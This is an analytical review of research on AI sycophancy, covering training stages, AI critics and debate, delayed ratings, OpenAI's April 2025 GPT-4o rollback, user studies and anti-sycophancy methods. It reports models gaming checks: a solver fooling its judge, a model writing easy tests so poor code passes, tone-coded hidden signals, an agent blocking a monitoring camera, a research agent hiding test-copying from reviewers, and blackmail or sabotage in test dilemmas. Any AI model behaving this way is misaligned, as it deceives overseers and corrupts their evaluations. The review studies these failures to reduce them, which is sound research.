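There is little evidence so far that a model that learns honesty from checkable answers also becomes less sycophantic where nobody can check. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three small open models after each stage of training. Two of the models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, were trained on checkable rewards in their final stage. The table shows their sycophancy scores before and after that stage.

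| Test | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 63.8% → 67.9% | 45.1% → 45.7% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 81.8% → 93.5% | 92.0% → 93.5% |
| Protects the feelings or self-image of a user seeking advice | 87.9% → 86.8% | 73.7% → 74.0% |

Most of the changes are small, and five of the six are increases. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) used a different test of whether OLMo 3 gives up correct answers under pressure, and its score stayed stable through the same stage. Neither study compared this stage with an equal amount of other training, so the large rise in agreement with opinions may have another cause. Still, it makes sense that checkable rewards wouldn't reduce sycophancy. A maths problem with a known answer rarely comes with a user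 who is attached to a wrong one, so the model doesn't have to learn to disappoint users.

These two studies also suggest a limit to what delaying approval can achieve. Yang and colleagues found that before preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between answers, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they were afterwards. Earlier training stages had taught them by example. Blank and colleagues did find that preference training had a large effect on OLMo 3, which gave in to objections 12% of the time before it and 32% afterwards. But the data contained no examples of the model wrongly giving in to an objection. In many of the comparisons, a large model had written the preferred answer and a small model the rejected one, and the large model happened to be far more sycophantic. When the researchers swapped the labels, the rate fell to 0.6%. No rater had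 rewarded agreement, so making raters wait for outcomes would not have prevented the problem.

### Can an AI critic take the place of the outcome?

When nobody can check an answer automatically, a second AI could act as a critic and point out mistakes to the rater. If the rater can confirm what the critic finds, this raises *q*. If she has to take its word, the critic is more like a fallible political commentator, whose mistaken criticism can make pandering worse.

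Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested a critic during training at Google DeepMind. They trained an AI model to solve maths problems, and a weaker model judged its solutions without seeing the correct answers. In a second version, the judge also read a critique attacking the solution. The same model wrote the solutions and the critiques, and was rewarded in each role for persuading the judge.

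Without the critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. Adding the critic kept the judge's reliability roughly steady for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when a program checked the answers, so the critic closed nearly half of the gap between using the judge alone and using the program.

But the judge favored longer critiques, so in early trials the critic learned to write longer and longer ones and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which they concede also stops a critic from properly explaining a complicated error.

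A critic also has to be more likely to be right than the user's belief to change the rater's mind. Suppose a rater thinks the belief is 70% likely to be right, and a critic that is right 65% of the time labels it wrong. She should then think the belief is 56% likely to be right, so she will still prefer the answer that agrees with the user. If the critic is right 80% of the time, the probability falls to 37% and she should prefer the correction.

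Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found a similar condition in experiments on code and logic puzzles. Critics helped AI judges in three of five model pairings, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own once it had a critique to read.

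Debate between AIs may help people more than it helps AI judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose little-known scientific and technological subjects and arranged for about half of their participants to start with a mistaken belief. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two AIs. It did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer. Debate made some AI judges more accurate and others less accurate.

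Other ways of helping people have worked less well. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people an AI's two most likely answers with explanations. The participants' accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had got right, but not significantly on those it had got wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that people checking facts did worse when they saw an AI's mistaken verdict and reasoning than when they had no help. A debate made no difference in that experiment, possibly because people ignored it. An AI critic that shares the chatbot's mistakes would not help raters catch them.

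### When the outcome is a poor guide

Some outcomes take years to appear. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping a simulation early shrinks as the simulation covers more time, though it can shrink slowly. If the user cares 10% less about each successive month, stopping ten months after the advice could still leave an error of up to 31% of the largest possible difference in value between two pieces of advice.

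Developers could instead ask raters to think about the long run, which can change their answers. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), people rated GPT-4o and GPT-5 about equally overall but preferred GPT-4o when asked about long-term benefit. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) had people rank answers separately by what an advice-seeker would want now and by what would help later. But the second ranking is still a forecast, so an AI that is good at raising false hopes could influence it too.

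Luck can also mislead raters who know the outcome. Suppose one investment does slightly better than another 95% of the time and ruins the investor the other 5%. Raters who compare one outcome of each will prefer the risky advice 95% of the time. A reward model trained on these comparisons will score the risky advice about 2.9 units higher on the usual scale, because each comparison records which outcome was better but not by how much. A simulator could reduce this problem by showing each rater many possible outcomes at once. Lang and colleagues show that an AI that can influence which outcomes raters see may also learn to hide bad luck and go to unnecessary trouble to reveal good luck.

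When users don't follow advice, the outcome may reveal little about whether it was good. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), which studies AIs that advise other AIs, sorts advice into followed, partly followed, ignored and unobservable. A warning, however, may be hardest to judge when the user heeds it. Someone who opens a restaurant against a chatbot's advice will find out whether the chatbot was right, but someone who listens may never know, and may resent the chatbot for talking him out of it. Similarly, participants in the shopping study who didn't buy anything got no new information before giving their second rating.

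A simulator could show him what would have happened, but only if it can predict how restaurants do. Liang and colleagues' method still worked when the simulator was as small as the chatbot, although true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12. But that simulator only had to determine whether a product had a listed feature. Predicting whether a restaurant will succeed is much harder, and a simulator may overestimate its chances just as the user does. The chatbot can't raise the simulator's estimates, but training could still teach the chatbot to recommend whatever the simulator already overrates.

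## Do time horizons and reputation discipline an AI as they do an official?

An official who makes an unpopular decision early in his term has time to be proved right, and he knows when the voters will judge him. A chatbot has no election day, but people's approval shapes it during training, again when the developer chooses which version to release, and again when customers decide which product to use. Each of these stages allows a different amount of time for the chatbot's answers to be proved right or wrong.

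### What corresponds to re-election?

In the simplest form of RLHF, each score covers a single reply, and nothing the user does afterwards affects it. If an answer annoys her today and saves her money next month, only the annoyance affects the score. Judges and senators changed their decisions most when an election was near, and a model in this kind of training is always in a similar position because each reply is about to be scored.

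Developers also compare whole versions of a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes tests in which a small number of users try a candidate version while the company looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between side-by-side replies, and how they use the product. The time horizon is the length of the test, so bad advice counts against a version only if its effects appear before the test ends.

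Such tests can detect preferences too slight to decide most elections. If 100,000 people rate each of two versions and about half approve of each, a difference of half a percentage point in approval is more than twice the standard error. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If each of five updates raised the odds of agreeing with a mistaken user by 10%, a model that started out agreeing 30% of the time would end up agreeing 41% of the time.

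Customers choosing between products have the longest horizon, since they can cancel a subscription months after taking bad advice, once they know how it turned out. But cancelling punishes the company, and the model changes only if the company works out why they left.

Training and testing can change a model even if it doesn't expect to face a vote, so a developer who wants the model to have a longer time horizon has to change when they collect approval or what they ask people to approve.

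### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see a problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

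OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changing how much each signal counts can do this even if neither signal changes. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction one point above agreement, and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score agreement 1.5 points above the correction. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the correction wins by half a point. If the two have equal weight, agreement wins by a quarter of a point. The ranking reverses when the primary signal's weight falls below 60%.

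Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not test for sycophancy, its other tests generally looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI released the model based on the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The longer account published days later puts more weight on the mixture of signals and the missing tests. The speed of the reversal also suggests that users' outcomes did little to prompt it, since few users could have learned in four days that a business plan was bad or that a quarrel had been their own fault. They could notice the flattery because it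 was so obvious. A model that agreed only slightly too often might have gone on doing so for much longer.

It also helped that the flattery became public. Du and colleagues point out that coworkers often see a person flatter his boss and may ridicule him for it, whereas a chatbot usually flatters one user in private. The April update drew a public backlash, so people could judge replies the chatbot had written to someone else. That probably made them harder to please than the people who had tested the model on their own conversations.

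OpenAI faced the opposite complaint in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. So many users objected that the company gave paying customers the older model back within days. They may have missed GPT-4o's warmth or been used to it, but they weren't asking for the April update, which was long gone. Still, a developer watching both episodes would learn that customers punish both gross flattery and the loss of a model they have grown attached to.

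### How often do chatbots take the user's side?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on questions about personal matters and found that they endorsed what users had done or planned "49% more often than humans". TechRadar's *I find it sycophantic but it gives me dopamine hits* restated this as chatbots being almost 50% more sycophantic than people.

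The 49 is in percentage points and, according to Stanford (2026), covers two sets of questions. On the first, general requests for advice, people endorsed the asker's conduct 39% of the time and the models 87% of the time on average. That is a gap of 48 points, and it makes the models more than twice as likely to endorse the conduct. The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the forum's verdict was yes, so the human rate was zero by design, and the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. On a third set, describing harmful or dishonest acts, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

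Most replies to the general requests for advice and the harmful acts took no clear side, and these rates leave those replies out. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the counts for the general advice questions, so the omitted replies to those questions can be included.

| Share of all replies to requests for advice | People | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|
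| Clearly endorsed what the asker did or planned | 12% | 25% |
| Clearly disapproved | 19% | 3% |
| Took no clear side | 69% | 72% |

The models endorsed people about twice as often as other people did, but the larger difference is that they hardly ever told anyone they were wrong.

The human replies came from newspaper columnists and top-voted Reddit commenters. Both write for an audience, and readers with no stake in the quarrel may reward bluntness. A friend answering in private might have been gentler, so part of the gap may come from whose approval the respondent seeks rather than from whether the respondent is a human or a machine. The models are also old by now, since the researchers tested them between March and August 2025 and the newest was GPT-5.

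### Do users punish it or reward it?

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a quarrel where Reddit readers had blamed the person who posted about it, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed one of their real quarrels with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's conduct as either justified or unjustified. The table compares people who got agreeable replies with those who got disapproving ones.

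| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to apologise or make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with the reply's warmth also varied | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined quarrel, with the reply attributed to a person or to an AI | +43% | −21% |
| Their own quarrel, in a live chat | +25% | −10% |

People who got replies that agreed with them rated the replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the live chat, they also trusted the chatbot 8% to 9% more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less, but the reply influenced them just as much.

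One chatbot in the live experiment approved of whatever the person had done and the other condemned it, regardless of the facts, so neither was candid. Participants may have disliked the second chatbot because it was unfair to them. The experiment had no balanced chatbot, partly because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. A developer can conclude that agreement does better than reflexive blame, but can't tell from this experiment how well an honest adviser would do against a flatterer.

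Braden Hall and William Hart published a smaller experiment in October 2026, and Lee (2026) describes the results in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"). Each of 438 participants chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it, and one was a popular model without special instructions.

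People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the one that challenged them felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their own thinking more fully. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

In the political models, voters dismiss a candid official because they can't tell that he is serving them well. Hall and Hart's participants had some sense that the challenging chatbot was useful, but it still attracted them less. If users want company more than they want to be right, letting them see outcomes first won't fully remove the bias towards agreement. But the participants reported only how they felt after one conversation about one kind of problem. Nobody measured whether the challenged group made better decisions, or which chatbot people would still be using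 a year later.

Other research suggests that users often mistake agreement for fairness. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports on experiments in which people tended to see agreeable chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026), a University of Michigan report, describes how people turn against chatbots that disagree with them on social issues. In Morris's model, an adviser loses trust when his advice matches what a biased adviser would say, but a chatbot seems to lose trust for any disagreement, whichever side the user is on.

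The experiments that PsyPost describes also separated two parts of sycophancy. One-sided facts did most to make people's views more extreme and certain, while validation did most to make the conversation enjoyable. A chatbot might therefore keep much of its appeal by being warm toward the person while presenting the evidence even-handedly.

### Surer without being nearer the truth

In the political models, the official can change how likely voters think the popular action is to be right only through the choice he makes. A chatbot can also supply the evidence its user later judges it by. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that this can mislead even a user who reasons perfectly from what she sees.

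Suppose a user is trying to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the rule is "each number is two more than the last" and a 40% chance that it is "any even numbers", which is the actual rule. She tells the chatbot which rule she thinks is more likely and asks for another example. A sycophantic chatbot picks one that fits her guess, such as 8, 10, 12.

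Her rule would always produce an example like that, while the true rule would do so, say, one time in five. If she thinks the chatbot chose the example without regard to her guess, then by Bayes' rule her confidence rises from 60% to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2), or 88%. After three such examples she is 99.5% sure of the wrong rule. By then, an unbiased chatbot would almost certainly have shown her something like 2, 8, 14, which would have ruled out her guess.

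Batista and Griffiths prove a more general result. Suppose many users start with the same evidence, and the share who guess each rule equals that rule's probability given the evidence. If the chatbot draws each user's next example from the rule that user stated, the average belief across users does not change. In the example, the 60% who state the wrong rule move to 88% belief in it. Of the 40% who state the right rule, a fifth also move to 88% and the rest drop to zero. The average belief in the wrong rule is (0.6 × 0.88) + (0.4 × 0.2 × 0.88), which is still 60%, so the users have become more certain but, as a group, have learned nothing about the world.

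The researchers tested this on 557 people, who made three guesses at the rule with the help of GPT-5.1. The true rule was that all three numbers must be even.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from a list that fitted the true rule | 29.5% |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| As it liked, with instructions to be enthusiastic and validating | 11.8% |
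| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| As it liked, with no special instructions | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot did no better than the one told to confirm people's guesses, and it raised their confidence to a similar degree. Random examples worked five times as well, and also did better than examples chosen to contradict the participant. The difference between contradicting and confirming was too small to be statistically reliable, so a chatbot that simply opposes its user may not help her much either. The exact rates wouldn't carry over to advice about a marriage, since a number puzzle has a clear answer and no emotional stakes, and some participants dropped out, most often in the random group.

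This weakens reputation as a check in two ways. First, the user who is 99.5% sure has no reason to suspect the chatbot, because everything it showed her seemed to confirm that they were both right. Second, she is harder to correct. If a source that is right 80% of the time had contradicted her at the start, her confidence would have dropped from 60% to 27%. Now it would drop only to 98%, and she would probably conclude that the source was unreliable, so an honest rival to the chatbot would find it hard to win her over.

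### Would a longer horizon help?

After withdrawing the April update, OpenAI said it would revise its training to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". If a user finds out within a month that her chatbot talked her into a bad purchase, a rating collected at the end of that month should favour candour for the same reason that hindsight feedback does. But if she never learns the outcome, her later rating is no more based on results than an immediate one would be, and the chatbot has had another month to influence it.

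How the developer adds up satisfaction also matters. Suppose a candid chatbot earns a monthly rating of 5 and an agreeable one earns 3, but 80% of the candid chatbot's users return each month, compared with 90% of the agreeable one's. The average user then stays for five months with the candid chatbot and ten with the agreeable one. Total satisfaction is 25 for the first and 30 for the second, so a developer who maximises the total will train for agreement even though users are less happy with the agreeable chatbot each month. If both chatbots kept 90% of their users, the candid one would have the higher total, at 50 compared with 30.

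Cheng and colleagues fear that users will depend on agreeable chatbots instead of other people. Their experiments measured users' intention to return after a single session. This is weak evidence of dependence, but a developer with a long horizon would reward this kind of signal. Memory could strengthen the effect by giving a chatbot more information with which to tailor its agreement. OpenAI says it has seen users' stored memories make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that they do so broadly.

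Some researchers want to shorten the AI's time horizon instead. In tasks with several steps, ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an AI for early actions that raise its score later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that rewards each step only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be. The AI then gains nothing by setting up a later trick that the overseer hasn't foreseen.

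In one experiment, a model from Google's Gemini family first wrote tests for some code and then wrote the code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy, so that poor code would pass. With the short-horizon method, it scored lower on its own tests but wrote better code. In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the made-up data, nationality predicted the right decision perfectly. With ordinary training, but not with the short-horizon method, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. For instance, it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

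The overseer in these experiments had to judge each step by how promising it looked. The hidden signals came back when the researchers instead based approval on results, by passing each summary to a fixed copy of the model and checking the copy's loan decision. The trained model had learned what tone would sway the copy. A chatbot trained on simulated outcomes could in principle learn to sway the simulated user in the same way. Farquhar and colleagues mention the hindsight method of Liang and colleagues and argue that judging by foresight will be safer for future systems much more capable than people.

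But the loan experiment went wrong partly because the results themselves rewarded discrimination. Swaying a user towards an outcome does less harm if that outcome measures what is good for her. In the shopping experiments, the outcome was whether a television had the promised feature, which no choice of words could change. The user's satisfaction a month later is more dangerous to reward, because the chatbot can raise it by changing her mind.

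Short-horizon training also doesn't reduce ordinary sycophancy, as Farquhar and colleagues say. A chatbot that agrees with a false belief earns approval in a single step. An overseer who forecasts the value of advice can be persuaded to be too optimistic, a weakness that hindsight ratings were meant to remove. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems, where they think developers can still detect most misbehaviour by watching for it.

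An intermediate planning horizon may work best. In a third experiment, a simple simulated agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera monitored it. If it planned far enough ahead, it learned to block the camera with one box so that it could score twice. With a good overseer, an agent that looked only one step ahead did the task properly. When the overseer's forecasts were poor, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task at all, but there was still a range of horizons at which it did so without blocking the camera. A chatbot could perhaps learn from the results of each piece of advice without being rewarded for how long the user stays, though a simple box-pushing simulation is weak evidence for that.

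### Telling a model how it will be judged

A developer can lengthen the horizon in training, but a user might try to do so in conversation by telling the chatbot that she will check its answer. An official would respond to this warning because he wants to keep his job. A model trained on single replies has never had to prepare for a later evaluation, so it may not respond.

Training on short horizons doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues note that language models learn to write coherent paragraphs even though the first stage of their training rewards them only for predicting the next word. A model trained on a lot of text about people who fear being found out might imitate them.

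The experiments on users can't settle this, because they varied how chatbots treated people, not what the chatbots were told about how people would judge them. A useful test would take questions that a model answers correctly when asked neutrally, and have a user state a wrong belief about each. The model would always be told that the user will look up the answer tomorrow. In half the trials it would also be told that she will rate the reply today, and in the other half that she will rate it next week.

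Both versions mention checking, which works as a request for accuracy, so any improvement they share over a plain question could come from that request alone. They differ only in when the user rates the answer. A model that seeks approval should correct her more often when she will rate the answer next week. If the timing makes no difference, the model either has a fixed habit or doesn't connect its answer with the rating.

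## Does it help to free an AI's training from its users' approval?

A developer can stop using users' approval to decide what the model learns, instead of delaying that approval. This is the nearest thing in AI to appointing a judge, whom voters can't remove for an unpopular ruling. In Maskin and Tirole's model, appointing judges works best when the public knows little about the question and most candidates mean well. Unlike a state, which has to choose among existing candidates, a developer can try to train good aims into the model, so how much it helps to set approval aside depends largely on how well that training works.

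### Who judges the answers instead?

The smallest change is to have someone other than the user rate the answers. A user with a misconception who picks whatever she thinks is true will choose the answer that agrees with her. If only 20% of people share her misconception, randomly chosen raters who judge in the same way will prefer the correction 80% of the time, and the reward model will score it 1.39 units above agreement. If 70% share it, most raters will prefer agreement. Independent raters therefore protect a model from a user's uncommon mistakes but not from common ones. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, crowd workers rating replies to someone else still sometimes preferred a persuasive falsehood.

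A developer can also write down how the model should behave and have an AI judge answers by that text. Anthropic sets out its principles in *Claude's Constitution*, which it calls "the final authority on our vision for Claude". The company has Claude write training conversations that fit these principles and rank possible responses. In Valentine's *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* (2026), a W Magazine interview, the constitution's primary author, Amanda Askell, describes it as an attempt to explain to Claude what matters "so that it can use good judgment in difficult cases".

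OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for model behaviour. *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0* lists "Don't be sycophantic" and "Do not lie" among the rules in the February 2025 version. Under that version, the assistant also "may politely push back" against a request that conflicts with established principles or with the user's best interests. A model can leave out an unwelcome fact without lying, so preventing such omissions depends largely on how the AI judge interprets the rule against sycophancy.

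Written principles can be read in different ways. Anthropic describes a study that gave models from four developers more than 300,000 questions in which values conflict. The researchers found thousands of contradictions or ambiguities in the developers' specifications. If one principle favours kindness and another favours candour, the AI judge has to choose between them, and its own training on human approval may influence the choice. Written standards can also encourage agreement without any user ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' scoring guides for values such as social harmony had this effect, though it was slight.

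### A penalty on agreement

A model also learns useful things from users' approval, such as writing clearly, so a developer may want to remove only the reward for agreeing with users' mistakes. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that would do this in their idealised account of training.

They require that when a user believes something false, the trained model agrees no more often than the starting model did. Many possible models satisfy this. Shapira and colleagues pick the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They prove that only one model fits, and that a developer can get it by subtracting an amount λ from the reward of every agreeing answer:

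λ = ln(*A*/*C*) / *k* if *A* is greater than *C*, and 0 otherwise.

As before, *k* is the strength of optimisation. *A* is the average weight, e^(*kr*), of the starting model's agreeing answers, and *C* is the average weight of its corrections.

If every agreeing answer scores one unit more than every correction, λ is 1, which cancels the advantage. A model that agreed 30% of the time before training still does so afterwards. Without λ, it would agree 54% of the time when *k* is 1. In the earlier example where one correction in ten was unusually well written, λ is 0.51 when *k* is 1. It is zero when *k* is 3, because optimisation that strong already favours the corrections.

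All agreeing answers to a prompt lose the same amount, so training still favours the better ones among them. The same is true of corrections.

The penalty stops agreement from rising but doesn't remove agreement the model already had. Yang and colleagues' models were almost as sycophantic before preference training as after it, so the penalty would have prevented little. It would have helped more on Blank and colleagues' test, where preference training caused much of the problem.

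To apply the penalty, a developer has to know when the user is wrong and whether an answer agrees with her. Training can use questions with known answers, but detecting agreement is harder. Shapira and colleagues suggest an AI judge, a small classifier, or a probe that reads the model's internal activity. All of these can make mistakes, which the model may learn to exploit during training. For example, it might learn to endorse a belief through what it emphasises, and a detector could classify the answer as neutral.

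A separate penalty for each prompt would also take a lot of computation and might not work on new prompts, so the paper proposes a single penalty. A single penalty holds agreement steady only on average. Suppose medical and historical questions are equally common, and the starting model agrees with 30% of users' mistakes on each. Agreement scores two units higher than correction on medical questions and the same as correction on historical ones, and *k* is 1. A single penalty of about 1.2 keeps the average at 30%, but the model now agrees with 49% of medical mistakes and 11% of historical ones.

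Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty. They cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made the highest-scoring answers less sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues leave open how much more of ordinary training's benefit their minimal penalty would preserve than a cruder penalty would.

### Does good behaviour carry over to new situations?

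A developer can also train a model on examples of the behaviour it wants, such as an assistant correcting a user. But the model may learn to behave well only in situations like those in the examples.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this problem with a different kind of misbehaviour. They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often each copy misbehaved in fictional dilemmas where it could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

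| Training data | Approximate size, in tokens (word fragments) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the test, where the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, where the AI also reasons about its ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| More dilemmas with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

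The advice resembled the test least, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only had to discuss it. Training on it worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that resembled the test, and the resulting model also misbehaved least in a broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution, and when the researchers left out this step, misbehaviour was 19%.

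In another experiment, researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

These results give some reason to think candour could carry over too. The users asking for advice could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule, so good advice would often have been unwelcome. But the main tests measured blackmail and sabotage, and a model that does neither may still praise a user's bad business plan.

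The improvement also lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that stage rewarded harmless behaviour, so it encouraged the same kind of behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a reward that encourages exploitation. A model that had learned to value candour might therefore stop valuing it if later training rewarded agreement.

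In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy, in small open models. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, and each attempt trained a model for about half an hour. The agents tried to raise a combined score on three to five tests. Another test, which the agents never saw, measured whether the improvement carried over.

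Sycophancy, which the researchers defined as caving to a user's stated belief, improved the least of the ten failures. The agents' best attempt out of 221 closed 26% of the gap between the original model's scores and perfect ones. A model that started at 50% on every test would reach 63%. For deception, the agents closed 82% of the gap. The tests and models differed between failures, so this doesn't prove that sycophancy is the hardest to fix. The best of four ideas from human researchers closed 12% of the gap for sycophancy, though they had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing results.

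Nearly all the agents' methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on non-sycophantic answers it had generated itself. The best methods also helped on the unseen test and on a model twice as large. But when agents optimised for a single test, the improvement didn't generalise. When the researchers required more original methods, the winning method for sycophancy scored at least as well on the tests the agents could optimise for, but did worse in open-ended conversations with an AI auditor.

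One agent planned to copy the format of a sycophancy test into its training data and hide this from the reviewer. The researchers caught this and excluded it. A human developer who wants a good score on a public test may be tempted to do something similar, and the score would then be weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary conversations.

Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, also report that an automated agent reduced sycophancy. Chen and colleagues tested the approach on a larger model by having Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap across all ten failures combined, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. They didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

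Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less optimistic. Drawing on Anthropic's experience with its own models, he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement rather than the result of one experiment, but it is a reason not to assume that Kutasov and colleagues' best result is typical. They tried many sets of training data, and most carried over less well than the advice did.

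### Contradicting users who are right

A model can do well on many tests of sycophancy by disagreeing with everyone. Suppose that users who state a belief are right 80% of the time, and that a model endorses 98% of their true beliefs and 40% of their false ones. After training, it endorses 85% of the true beliefs and 10% of the false ones. A test that uses only false beliefs would show a large improvement, even though the model's share of correct responses fell from 90% to 86% overall.

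The agreement penalty could have this effect if a developer applied it to users who were right. If a model would otherwise agree with them 90% of the time, a penalty of one unit lowers that rate to 77% when *k* is 1 and to 31% when *k* is 3.

Some models seem to overcorrect. Claude Fable 5 leaned away from users' beliefs about nutrition, Claude Sonnet 5 gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, and Bottman and Oblomkov's code models rejected many correct programs. Only Bottman and Oblomkov varied the reward, so it isn't clear whether training against sycophancy caused the problem in the two Claude models.

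Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly lowered a model's scores in maths, general knowledge or following instructions. With the larger models, they also rejected methods that made the model refuse harmless requests more often. A model that had learned to contradict people who were right might pass all these checks, because the test questions don't usually include the user's opinion.

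Developers can reduce this risk by including users who are right, both in training and in testing. They could take a question with a known answer, write one message from a user who believes that answer and another from a user who doesn't, and reward the model for reaching the same conclusion in both. A model that always agreed or always disagreed with the user would be wrong half the time. The model would still need other examples in which the user offers good evidence, or it might learn to ignore users altogether.

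### Who corrects an insulated model?

A judge who never faces the voters can pursue a mistaken aim for his whole career. Similarly, a model whose training doesn't depend on users' approval might keep giving advice that they are right to dislike.

A developer can still correct a model without training it on users' approval. Askell told Valentine that it is important for models to be "very responsive to human oversight right now". A model that accepts retraining is more like an adviser whose employer can replace him than a judge with life tenure. Users can still report bad answers, and the developer can check whether the reports are right instead of training the model to avoid complaints.

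This works only if the developer finds the mistake. Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in the blackmail tests, but Kutasov and colleagues say their audits can't rule out that it would take harmful action on its own in other situations.

Users are also the best judges of some things. Someone planning a birthday dinner knows better than any independent rater whether she wants a long menu or a short one. A developer could let her approval shape the model's style and choice of suggestions while using other evidence to judge its factual claims. But a thumbs-up covers the whole answer, so the developer can't tell which part she liked. The agreement penalty helps because it removes one known distortion and leaves the rest of her rating in place.

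### When the developer's approval counts

If users' approval no longer shapes the model, the approval of whoever designs the training does, and the model might learn to please its developer instead. Prendergast's analyst had a reason to report what his manager already believed, and training can likewise favour answers the developer's AI judge is already inclined to accept.

Kutasov and colleagues found a case where a developer's mistakes carried over to the model being trained. When they used Anthropic's own reward model to select training examples, the resulting model misbehaved more than when they used an AI judge with specific instructions. They think the reward model was a poor measure of how an AI should behave in those dilemmas.

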